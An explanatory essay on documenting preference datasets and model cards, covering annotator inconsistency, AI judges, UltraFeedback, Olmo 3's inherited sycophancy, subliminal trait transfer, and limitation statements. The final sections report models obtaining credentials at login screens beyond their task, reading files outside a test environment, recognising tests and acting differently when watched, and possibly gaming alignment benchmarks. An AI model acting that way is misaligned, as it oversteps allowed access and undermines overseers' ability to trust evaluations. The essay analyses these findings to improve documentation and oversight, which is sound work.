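Individual labels are most useful if they reflect something lasting about the people who gave them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many do not. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Some annotators may have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, which the paper calls a non-attitude. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, or misread the task.

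Their diagnostics compare answers that should match: answers to the same item on different occasions, to the same content in different words, to the same pair in reverse order, and to different items that involve the same value. They applied the first two to existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, by Li and colleagues, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Both analyses used numerical ratings, not choices between pairs.

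Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, they identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

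They claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. To get these figures, they split annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five people and labelled each prompt harmful or harmless by majority vote.

The detailed results support smaller numbers than 18.6% and 13.19 points. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, although only the first result comes from removing inconsistent annotators. The 13.19 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

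The way they measured inconsistency is a more serious problem. For this analysis, they used no repeated items and instead measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as harm to children, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of very different severity, so someone who judges every prompt on its own details could vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, and would look inconsistent. A person who rates everything about children at 90 and everything about finance at 10 would look very consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings, because some of them may just have reacted to alarming topics.

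The evidence from PRISM has other explanations too. Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 apparent inconsistencies, but only 65 involved identical responses, so many of the others may have been fair judgements of different answers. Even the 44 strictest cases may reflect context, because PRISM participants scored up to four opening responses side by side. The same bland greeting could score higher beside a broken reply than beside a warm one. The researchers also selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

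A defender of current practice could argue that groups are reliable even if individuals are not. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, overall preferences from random halves of the data matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had new groups of 30 people repeat 30 probability judgements. Their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the originals, and at 0.97 after a slight change of wording. If each judgement independently matches a shared preference 80% of the time, a majority of five will match it 94% of the time.

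This reply is strong when errors are random and several people judge each item. It is weaker when a dataset has one judge per pair, because the reward model then has to average out errors across similar prompts. Averaging also can't remove an error that most people share. Rewording the reactor prompt lowered the average harm rating from 80 to 65, and more annotators of the same kind would probably reproduce that gap. It is debatable whether the gap is an error, since a single researcher decided that the two requests were equivalent.

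Inattention is another possible cause. *How Humans Help LLMs* models annotators as either judging an item carefully or flipping a coin. If people with firm preferences were careful 60% of the time, they would repeat their choices 68% of the time, the same rate as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. However, people can pass an obvious check and still rush a difficult comparison.

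On balance, Ghafouri and colleagues give good reasons to distrust a single rating of a greeting or a borderline prompt. They have not shown that removing their "inconsistent" annotators produces better labels, and they leave open whether it would improve a reward model. It is still worth following their cheapest recommendation, which is to repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 5%, the invented company would need 1,000 extra judgements, or about 17 per contractor if they shared the work equally. But three people did half the work, so the other 57 would get only about nine repeats each, and the company would have to repeat a larger share of their items to reach the minimum.

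### Which open questions a datasheet could answer

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues published a list of questions about preference data. Lambert's 2026 textbook repeats most of them and adds one about whether finished models behave as the annotators' instructions intended. A datasheet could answer some of these questions, but others require an experiment.

| Question | What a datasheet could report | What would need an experiment |
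|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data, and are they diverse? | Numbers, backgrounds and shares of the work | Nothing further |
| Does the developer treat disagreement as noise or as information? | The rule for combining votes, and the votes themselves | Whether another rule gives a better model |
| Do professionals follow the instructions or their own values? | The instructions | Judging the same pairs under different instructions |
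| Does repetitive labelling change people's preferences? | The order and time of each judgement | Repeating pairs early and late in the work |
| How does the interface affect the labels? | Screenshots and the rating scale | Assigning interfaces at random |
| Do paid annotators' preferences match those of users? | Who the annotators and intended users are | Having both groups judge the same pairs |
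| Do pairwise choices capture what people want? | The type of feedback collected | Comparing choices with ratings or written comments |
| How many people does it take to represent a population? | The number of people and how the developer recruited them | Testing how results change with more people |
| Does the finished model behave as the instructions intended? | The instructions and the planned behaviour | Testing the model against them |

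Lambert and colleagues also ask whether training should give a judgement about healthcare the same weight as one about food. A datasheet could report how many pairs cover each topic, and an experiment could show how different weights affect the model. Neither would determine how much more a medical error should count, so the developer has to decide and should explain its choice.

The invented company nearly ran one of these experiments by accident when it changed its instructions, but the contractors judged different pairs before and after the change. If the later labels favour longer answers, the cause could be the new instructions, different prompts or two months of practice. The company could have tested whether the instructions were the cause by having all the contractors judge the same 500 pairs in the same week, with a randomly chosen half using each set of instructions.

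## Labels from AI models and traits taken from other models

An AI model could have judged the invented company's 20,000 pairs far faster than 60 contractors could. Suppose the company uses one to add another 10,000 pairs and writes "labelled by AI" in the datasheet. The hospital would learn as little from that phrase as from "experienced annotators".

An AI judge has a version, a set of instructions and its own tendencies, rather than an age or first language. It also supplies every label, whereas the three fastest contractors supplied half, so collecting more pairs from the same judge can't average out its biases.

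### What replaces the demographic table

For the 10,000 new pairs, a useful description might look like this:

| Fact | Possible entry | What the hospital can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, developer and dated version | Whether anyone could repeat the labelling |
| Prompt and written principles | Full text, including "prefer answers that refer users to a professional" | Why the chosen answers are cautious |
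| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, one judgement per pair | How much chance affected the labels |
| Order of presentation | Both orders; 900 pairs with conflicting verdicts dropped | Whether position decided the close calls |
| Known biases | Picks the longer answer in 66% of pairs | What else "chosen" may mean |
| Human check | 500 random pairs; nurses agreed with the judge on 71% | How far to trust the other 9,500 |

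Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so at a high setting the same pair can get a different label on a second run.

The order in which an AI judge reads two answers can affect which one it picks. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested SteamSHP, a small reward model that reads two answers together and picks one. On pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, it was right 71.8% of the time when the preferred answer came first and 31.4% when it came second. So it picked the first answer about 70% of the time, almost regardless of which one was better. Larger judges may be much less sensitive to order, but a developer can easily check by presenting each pair in both orders.

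Results also depend on the judge. Cui and colleagues compared their own chat model's answers with those of older models, and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and three people judge the same 266 pairs. On questions from the UltraChat test set, their model won 73.5% of comparisons according to Claude, 61.0% according to GPT-4 and 46.3% according to the people, although both AI judges had the same prompt. On Evol-Instruct, the people favored the model more often than either AI judge did, so no simple correction would work. Each set contributed at most 100 pairs, but the 27-point gap between Claude and the people on UltraChat is still hard to dismiss.

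### UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, which supplied over 40% of the RLHFlow blend, was an early attempt to collect AI feedback on a large scale. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. They used GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave it all four answers at once, with a written description of what each score meant, and required a reason for each score.

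This is good documentation by the standards of 2023. Cui and colleagues list the 17 models, reproduce the scoring template for instruction-following, and warn that AI judges can be biased towards certain positions, lengths and styles. But they identify the judge only as "GPT-4", with no dated version, and give neither the sampling settings for the scoring nor the order in which GPT-4 saw the four answers. They did randomise the order when they tested their finished model, so they knew it could matter.

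GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it graded some of its own answers. The GPT models received the highest average scores on all four criteria. They may well have deserved them, but the averages can't rule out favouritism. However, in one published example, a question about when to take vitamin D, GPT-4 gave its own answer 4 for instruction-following because it lacked detail, and gave 5 to a much longer answer from Llama 2. The higher score could reflect fair grading or a bias towards longer answers.

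As a human check, three students judged 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. This gives some support for using GPT-4 to judge ordinary chat questions, but only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. On coding, maths and logic, GPT-4 declared fewer ties and more losses for the researchers' model than people did, and results based on an expert's correct answers were closer to the human verdicts. Developers should therefore report human checks by topic, since a single agreement rate can hide a judge's weakness in one topic.

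UltraFeedback's four scores also have to become one label before anyone can train on pairs. Suppose two answers about painkillers get these scores:

| | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Plain average | Average with the first two counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.00 |

The plain average makes B the chosen answer, and the weighted average makes it A. GPT-4's judgements are the same in both cases, so the developer's formula decides the label. *Helpful or Safe?* criticises a widely used version of UltraFeedback for this. That version reduces the four scores to one verdict per prompt, which the paper argues forces a choice between values when helpfulness conflicts with safety. The choice is harder to see because safety is not one of the four criteria. A model card entry that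 reads "Trained on UltraFeedback" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the version and the formula.

### Olmo 3

A more recent example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 promises the entire "model flow", with full traceability back to the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. One part has 125,000 pairs, for which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. Another has 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations.

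Nobody judged the remaining 125,000 pairs. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen answer, and another with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected one. This method, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model usually writes the better answer. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. When Ai2 trained its reasoning model to imitate more of the larger Qwen model's reasoning, the model got worse, but the same texts became useful once Ai2 paired them with worse ones. In the documentation for these pairs, the names of the two models and the rule of preferring the larger one's answer replace the table of annotator demographics.

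Olmo 3's documentation names the specific release of its judge model, which UltraFeedback's does not. Outsiders can also count how often each model in the pool wrote a chosen or rejected answer, as Blank and colleagues did. They couldn't do the same for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 release whose data also came from an AI judge and a pool of models, because its documentation doesn't specify which model wrote which response. Olmo 3's labels can't be fully traced either, because its judge, GPT-4.1, is a closed model. Ai2 can publish the model's judgments but not the training behind them.

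### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

Blank and colleagues used those records to study sycophantic agreement, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They challenged each answer with 11 different prompts, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

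Olmo 3 gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards, and later reinforcement learning had little effect on the rate. Yet the preference data contains no obvious examples of giving in. Only 4% of it is multi-turn, and a search found just 11 conversations in which the user made a factual correction. In those, both answers complied with the request and the chosen one was simply better.

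The increase came mainly from the delta learning pairs. On the same test, the larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Direct preference optimisation learns from the contrast within each pair, so when one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the student learns whatever distinguishes the two writers, including differences the developer never meant to teach. Blank and colleagues summarise the difference in sycophancy as

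ln(s_C / s_R)

Here s_C is the rate at which the model that wrote the chosen answers gave in on the test, and s_R is the rate for the model that wrote the rejected answers. The logarithm is zero when the two rates are equal and about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, it accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

The most striking result came from swapping the labels. With the larger model's answers chosen, the student gave in 35% of the time. With the smaller model's answers chosen, it gave in 0.6% of the time. The prompts and the answers were identical in both runs. (Nobody should take the swap as a remedy, because it trains the student to prefer the weaker model's answers.)

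These runs don't fully establish that sycophancy itself passed from one model to another. Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the formula may partly measure the difference in capability, and the student may have learned to act like a larger model in general. The distinction matters less for documentation, because in either case a reader who knew which model wrote each side could have predicted trouble.

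Inspecting the data would have been a poor substitute, since removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method had little effect on sycophancy. Training only on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that direct preference optimisation did, while six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as direct preference optimisation. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 also caused a smaller increase, probably because their chosen answers came from many models instead of one very sycophantic model.

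### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In Blank and colleagues' experiment, the student was trained on text by the model it came to resemble. Other experiments use number sequences instead. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes the basic design. Researchers fine-tune a teacher model to favour a particular animal, have it generate sequences of numbers, filter them, and train a student on the result. They then compare the student's probability of naming that animal with that of a control student trained on numbers from an unmodified model. Researchers call the transfer of a trait through such unrelated data subliminal learning.

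*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) shows that biased AI judges can pass their bias to neutral student models through preference labels alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the finding to a common form of reinforcement learning, where the student writes several answers to each prompt and the judge scores each one once. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. Suppose the judge has a hidden preference for owls and gives slightly higher scores to answers that an owl-loving version of the student would be more likely to write. Each update then moves the student slightly towards that preference, even if no answer mentions owls.

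Comparing a judge with a neutral judge can miss most of the first judge's influence on a model. In the same paper's design, 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect was common to all of them, and the comparison subtracts that part. A developer who writes "we used a neutral judge" has therefore not shown that the judge had little influence.

These experiments deliberately planted a harmless trait, a liking for owls, so they can't show how often models pick up traits this way by accident. But datasheets often say that the developer filtered the data for unwanted content, and the experiments weaken that assurance, because a filter that removes rude answers may still miss a tendency that no single answer shows.

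### The safety card template

Chae and colleagues call the lack of such information the "hidden heritage problem". A hospital that finds its chat model oddly reluctant to discuss painkillers can't tell whether the developer chose that behaviour or whether it came from another model's answers. Their proposed safety card for open-weight models has several parts that would help:

| Part | What the developer fills in |
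|---|---|
| Base model | Name and checkpoint; any further pretraining, merging with other models or changes to the architecture |
| Upstream influence | Other models that shaped this one, their providers and whether they are open; how they did so; what they affected; their estimated share of the training and alignment data |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it, whether the developer filtered it, and which risks the developer cannot characterise |
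| Alignment stages | A row for each of seven stages, with boxes for whether the developer used it and where the feedback came from |
| AI feedback | The judge and its provider, the stage where the developer used it, the share of its feedback that people verified, and known biases |
| Derivative models | A notice that the safety findings apply only to this release |

The second row is the most valuable. It covers influence through data or feedback even when the developer copied no parameters. It also separates models that wrote training examples or scored answers from those that only judged the final tests. The developer also ticks separate boxes to show whether the upstream model may have affected capabilities, style, refusals or safety norms.

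The template lists seven alignment stages, from supervised fine-tuning to filters added after training, with separate rows for preference training, human feedback and AI feedback. This would stop a developer from using "RLHF" as a loose name for all of them. The AI feedback row has no fields for the judge's prompt, its sampling settings or the order of the answers, so a developer would have to put these in the notes.

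Blank and colleagues' results show a more serious gap in the template. It has a place to name both Qwen models as sources of synthetic data, but not to state which one wrote the chosen answers. The student that gave in 35% of the time and the one that gave in 0.6% of the time could therefore have identical entries. Adding a column for the model that wrote the chosen answers would fix this.

### A chat model after three rounds of fine-tuning

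The notice about derivative models is the hardest part to put into practice. Suppose three parties fine-tune the invented company's chat model in turn, and that somebody measures how often each version answers questions about overdoses safely:

| Party | Training data | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| The invented company | Its original 20,000 preference pairs | 95% |
| A customer service firm | 50,000 example answers written by a closed model | 93% |
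| A hobbyist | 30,000 pairs judged by an AI model | 80% |
| A medical software vendor | 5,000 example answers written by nurses | 79% |

The hospital downloads the vendor's version. If the vendor describes only its own work, it will tick "supervised fine-tuning with human feedback", and the hospital will assume the model learned from nurses. To prevent this, Chae and colleagues tell each developer to keep the section on upstream models and add to it. If all three parties do so, the hospital can trace the model's manner to the closed model and its preferences among answers to the hobbyist's AI judge.

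The template doesn't specify whether the estimated share of upstream data should cover only the vendor's own data or the whole chain. The vendor used no AI-written or AI-judged data, so it could enter 0%. Across the whole chain, AI models wrote or judged 80,000 of the 105,000 examples, or 76%, and this is the figure the hospital needs.

New tests can mislead in a similar way. According to the notice, anyone who fine-tunes a model must update or replace the card with new tests, and one box is for a comparison with the base model. The vendor's base model is the hobbyist's version, so the vendor can truthfully report a drop of one percentage point. The hospital would need to know about the drop of 16 points since the first release, which it can learn only if all four parties run the same test and pass on the results.

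Each party can also lose part of the record when passing it on. If each of the three has a 70% chance of passing it on intact, the hospital has a 34% chance of receiving all of it.

UltraFeedback's overlap with a benchmark was public from the start, but that information wasn't passed on with the data. Cui and colleagues stated in their paper that they had included every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness. They removed overlaps with only three other test sets and advised users to check for the rest. A Hugging Face user, natolambert, later pointed out in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* that the chat model Zephyr-7b-beta had trained on these questions, which probably inflated its score. The discussion closed for inactivity. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, another user, YodelJudo, asked whether a different model trained on a version of the same data had the same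 flaw, and whether a new version of that model would follow, since cleaned copies of the dataset existed by then.

Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed model cards and machine-readable records that hosting platforms would copy from each model to its descendants. This would prevent records from being lost by accident, but it wouldn't help if a developer left the first record blank.

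### Closed models, retired models and long forms

A developer often can't describe an upstream model because another company owns it. Chae and colleagues still recommend naming it, and provide a box for "upstream proprietary model behavior not fully characterized". Even this modest disclosure is useful, because the hospital would at least know which model's traits to look for. But some developers will have a reason not to name the model, especially if the provider's terms forbid training on its outputs.

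Once a provider withdraws a judge model, nobody can rerun it on the same pairs or test it with the pairs in reverse order, even if the developer recorded its exact version. The developer should therefore run both checks during labelling and save the judge's raw scores and written reasons with the final labels. UltraFeedback's separate scores and written reasons are more useful today than its single verdicts because other researchers can still combine the scores in a different way.

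The length of the form is probably the strongest practical objection. The template has eight numbered sections after its introduction, many with long lists of boxes, and a hobbyist who shares a model for free has little reason to complete them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden businesses without informing consumers. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, and that poor voluntary documentation may invite more burdensome regulation. The first point is fair, but it doesn't address whether anyone will fill in the card. Chae and colleagues also accept that developers may report selectively, and look to outside audits and platform checks to help.

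A developer with only ten minutes to document a preference dataset should first name the models that wrote each response in the pairs and the model that judged the responses. Ai2 recorded which models wrote the responses for Olmo 3, and outside researchers traced Olmo 3's sycophancy to two of those models in less than a year.

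## Limitations a reader can act on

The "Limitations" section of the card for the invented company's chat model has one sentence: "The model may produce harmful content." That is true of every chat model, so the hospital learns nothing about this one in particular.

### Limitations, disclaimers, bugs and untested conditions

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that could affect its findings and claims. It distinguishes limitations from research ethics, which concerns harm to the people studied, and from broader impacts, which concern later harm to society. In a model card or datasheet, the claims are the test results and recommended uses, so readers learn from a limitation statement when those claims hold less well than they might expect.

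Developers often put three other things under the same heading. The bug and the untested condition in this table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026.

| Statement | What readers learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | The release does worse in a particular situation | The reward model agrees with the contractors on 76% of test pairs, but on only 61% of those about health |
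| Disclaimer | Something might go wrong | The model may produce harmful content |
| Known bug | Something specific is broken, and somebody has fixed it or could | Earlier cards labelled some test runs "without thinking" although the models had thinking switched on |
| Untested condition | Nobody knows what would happen | Fable 5.1 read files outside a test environment; the evaluator fixed the flaw before testing Claude Opus 5, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have done the same |

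A bug belongs in the changelog, with the version that fixed it. Untested conditions need their own list, because readers can easily take a missing test to mean that no problem was found.

Readers can act on a limitation statement if it answers four questions:

1. Under what condition does the problem occur?
2. What happens, and how often?
3. How does the developer know?
4. What should the user do?

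Smith and colleagues developed their guidance for researchers with 30 participants and drew on a similar four-step process from medicine. In that process, researchers state where a limitation arose, explain its likely effect, discuss the alternatives they rejected, and describe what they did to reduce the problem. The fourth question here is different because a hospital has less use for the rejected alternatives than for advice.

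They also describe three common ways of writing about limitations. In a confessional, researchers beg reviewers to forgive the flaws in their work. In a dismissal, they mention a flaw only to play it down. In a reflection, they explain what the uncertainty means for their results. Only a reflection is likely to answer the four questions.

### How published statements do

The table applies the test to statements about three recent aligned models and one preference dataset. Willison (2025) quotes the passage on Claude Haiku 4.5.

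| Statement | Condition | Effect | Evidence | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: "Output quality varies by language" | No language named | Not stated | Not given there | None |
| Fable 5.1: models guess passwords at a login screen | Yes | Yes, in every trial | Yes | None for users |
| Haiku 4.5: full results of three extreme scenarios withheld because the model recognised the test | Yes | Results may not reflect real behaviour | "Many clear examples", no count | Implied: do not rely on this test |
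| GPT-6 Astra: an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability | None | None | None | None |
| UltraFeedback: the data includes every TruthfulQA question | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Check for other overlaps |

A hospital whose patients speak Tagalog can't act on the statement in Anthropic's card that "Output quality varies by language". The card reports results from two multilingual benchmarks almost 190 pages later, so a cross-reference to them would have helped.

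The login statement is much better because it identifies the situation in which the failure occurs. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without giving them a password. Every model tried to obtain credentials in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more drastic in about 20% of trials. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training, a separate classifier flagged credential misuse in only 0.43% of episodes. That classifier catches only clear-cut cases, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the login results, but a reader given only the overall rate would not have learned that the failure is almost certain in one common situation.

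Anthropic explains what it will change in future training but gives no advice to people who use the current model. They need to know whether it helps to give the model a login, or to tell it to stop at the login screen and ask.

OpenAI's sentence about GPT-6 Astra makes a sound point about evidence, but it applies equally to any model, so it is a disclaimer. UltraFeedback's warning names the benchmark and gives the extent of the overlap, which is nearly all a careful user needs, although it didn't prevent Zephyr from being contaminated.

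### "May produce harmful content", rewritten

The invented company could replace its sentence with this:

> Version 1.0 of the downloadable model gave unsafe advice in 20 of 400 English test conversations about overdoses (5%), as judged by two nurses. Its most common error was to miss that the caller needed urgent care. We have not tested other languages. The model should not be used with patients without a filter that sends questions about overdoses to a poison helpline. We have published 200 of the test prompts with this card.

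With 400 conversations, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. An outsider who runs the 200 published prompts should find about ten unsafe answers. Finding thirty would show that the statement is wrong or that the model has changed, whereas any result would fit the original sentence.

The company keeps the other 200 prompts private because a developer who fine-tunes the model could train on the published ones and get a perfect score without making the model's advice any safer on other questions.

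### Five defects of preference data

The dataset needs its own limitations section. Five defects are likely enough that the makers of any preference dataset should address them, even if they only report that they checked and found none.

| Defect | Possible entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Narrow language coverage | All 20,000 pairs are in English. Collect new pairs before relying on these preferences in another language. |
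| Label noise | Two contractors judged each of 2,000 pairs and agreed on 67%. Have clinicians judge the health pairs again before using them for a medical model. |
| Reward for length or tone | Contractors chose the longer response in 64% of pairs. Test your model on responses of equal length. |
| Dated prompts | Contractors wrote the prompts between January and April 2026. Remove or recheck pairs about prices, laws and drug guidance. |
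| A single idea of helpfulness | The first 12,000 pairs reward caution and the last 8,000 reward thoroughness. Train on the part that suits your use. |

Some of the best-known data is mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that about 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was in English, and Anthropic relied mainly on US workers for HH-RLHF. The labels therefore contain little evidence about whether the resulting models behave well or badly in other languages.

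Label noise matters most when the errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they do, though the evidence is debatable. Developers should therefore report who disagreed and about what, as well as how often.

Reward models can also learn the wrong criterion from correct labels. If the chosen responses in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding agreement. It then misranks pairs in which the better response corrects the user. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* calls such features shortcuts, and describes length as the most studied example. It proposes a training method that penalises the correlation between a reward model's scores and features such as length or tone.

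A developer could report the same correlation in a card, but should interpret it with some care because longer answers are sometimes better. A fairer check is to add sentences that carry no information to a few hundred answers and see whether their scores rise. To test the effect of a confident tone, the developer could reword answers to sound more certain without changing the facts, then compare the scores.

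The case that dated prompts are a limitation rests more on common sense than measurement. Laws and medical guidance change, and so do the tasks people give models. Pairs of chat replies from 2022, for example, contain little guidance on whether a model that controls a computer should guess a password.

The last defect comes from asking people to choose between two texts, which Lambert says captures "a broad and diverse function via extremely limited interactions". Two contractors may both choose the answer they find more helpful, but one may value brevity and the other reassurance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) contrasts PRISM, which treats differences between users as something to study, with datasets that treat them as noise. The makers of the second kind should state whose idea of helpfulness their data reflects.

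### Value Imprint

Outsiders sometimes have to supply what a dataset's documentation leaves out. The datasheet by Ganguli and colleagues covered only the red-team transcripts in HH-RLHF, so users of the preference pairs couldn't learn from it what values those conversations expressed. By the time *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset, people had downloaded it at least 109,200 times and used it to train more than 156 models.

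The researchers searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, and sorted the values discussed there into seven groups. Five of them labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand. On 200 texts that all five labelled separately, their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). They used the labels to train a classifier and ran it on about 410,000 texts from three datasets. In a check of 500 results, the classifier was right 84% of the time, but it was noticeably less accurate on empathy and well-being.

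These are the shares for the two most common groups in HH-RLHF and the rarest one:

| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

In WebGPT, 0.04% of the 19,578 texts is about eight texts. Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets emphasise useful information far more than social and civic values, and suggest requiring models for medicine to meet a minimum standard on medical ethics.

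The figures are a poor guide to what preference training rewards, because the chosen and rejected columns are almost identical. A reward model learns from the difference between the two, and this audit found hardly any. The method may explain why. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation differ only in the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (about 100 words), so its input may not have included that reply in longer conversations. For WebGPT, the researchers used the first answer in each record whether or not a judge had preferred it, and for Alpaca GPT-4 they used instructions with only one answer each.

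The labels also seem to follow the subject of a conversation more than the quality of the reply. For example, a user's question about how to buy a slave counted towards justice and rights. Another user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the "chosen" reply proposed calling women "Wombo". The researchers labelled this as civility and tolerance, though they noted that training on it could cause harm.

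*Value Imprint* is best read as a summary of what people discussed, with some alarming examples. Both would have been worth including in a datasheet. In the same year, Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed chosen responses and confirmed that harmful ones are common. The later method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* is better suited to finding what the labels reward.

### Why a good alignment score can be weak evidence

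Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a chat model is safe with distressed callers. Suppose also that a safe model would pass the developer's alignment test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%.

Suppose instead that the developer trained the model on scenarios very similar to those in the test. An unsafe model might have learned to pass 90% of the time without becoming safe elsewhere. A pass then raises the chance that the model is safe only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. The card shows the same score in both cases, so the hospital can't tell which calculation applies unless the developer describes the overlap between the training and test scenarios. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training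 has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

A model that recognises a test causes the same difficulty, because it may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full Haiku 4.5 results for this reason. The scenarios tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime, and it often remarked that they looked like tests. Anthropic suspected that it recognised other tests without saying so.

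Recognition of tests has since become more common in Anthropic's models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, examines the card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

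The 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Recognition can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use, although the obvious guess is that it improves behavior. Anthropic's analysis of an early version of Mythos 5.1 found cases where the model seemed to think the environment was fake and complied with a harmful request. The main complaint in cheema's post is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers don't know how to adjust their confidence.

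A card that reports alignment scores should therefore disclose:

- which tests share prompts, scenarios, tools or graders with training;
- how often the model recognised a test, including signs that appear only in its internal activity;
- how its behaviour changed when it did;
- which situations the tests did not cover;
- which failures other people found after the tests had missed them.

### The Fable 5.1 card

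Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers much of this list. It states that none of the alignment tests use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training, except where clearly marked. Outsiders can't verify this without the training data, but the claim is specific enough for an auditor with that data to check.

In the main test, an automated audit, other Claude models conducted about 4,100 sessions with Mythos 5.1 and scored its behaviour. Anthropic warns that the scores partly reflect the choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. This is a good limitation statement because readers learn from it not to treat a low score as a low rate of misbehaviour in real use.

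Anthropic also lists seven blind spots in the audit, including unrealistic test environments, very long tasks, work alongside other AI models, and languages other than English. A hospital planning a multilingual helpline could respond to the last of these by running its own tests in the languages it plans to offer.

The card reports how often the model mentioned a grader during training when the prompt hadn't. The rate was about 5% by the end of training in environments meant to train alignment. It was more than half at the start in long coding tasks and stayed fairly constant. Anthropic considers the 5% more worrying because a model that thinks about its alignment graders could undermine oversight.

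The card reports failures that Anthropic's own tests missed. External evaluators caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, and the card gives reasons that readers can dispute, such as that the model did not try to hide what it did.

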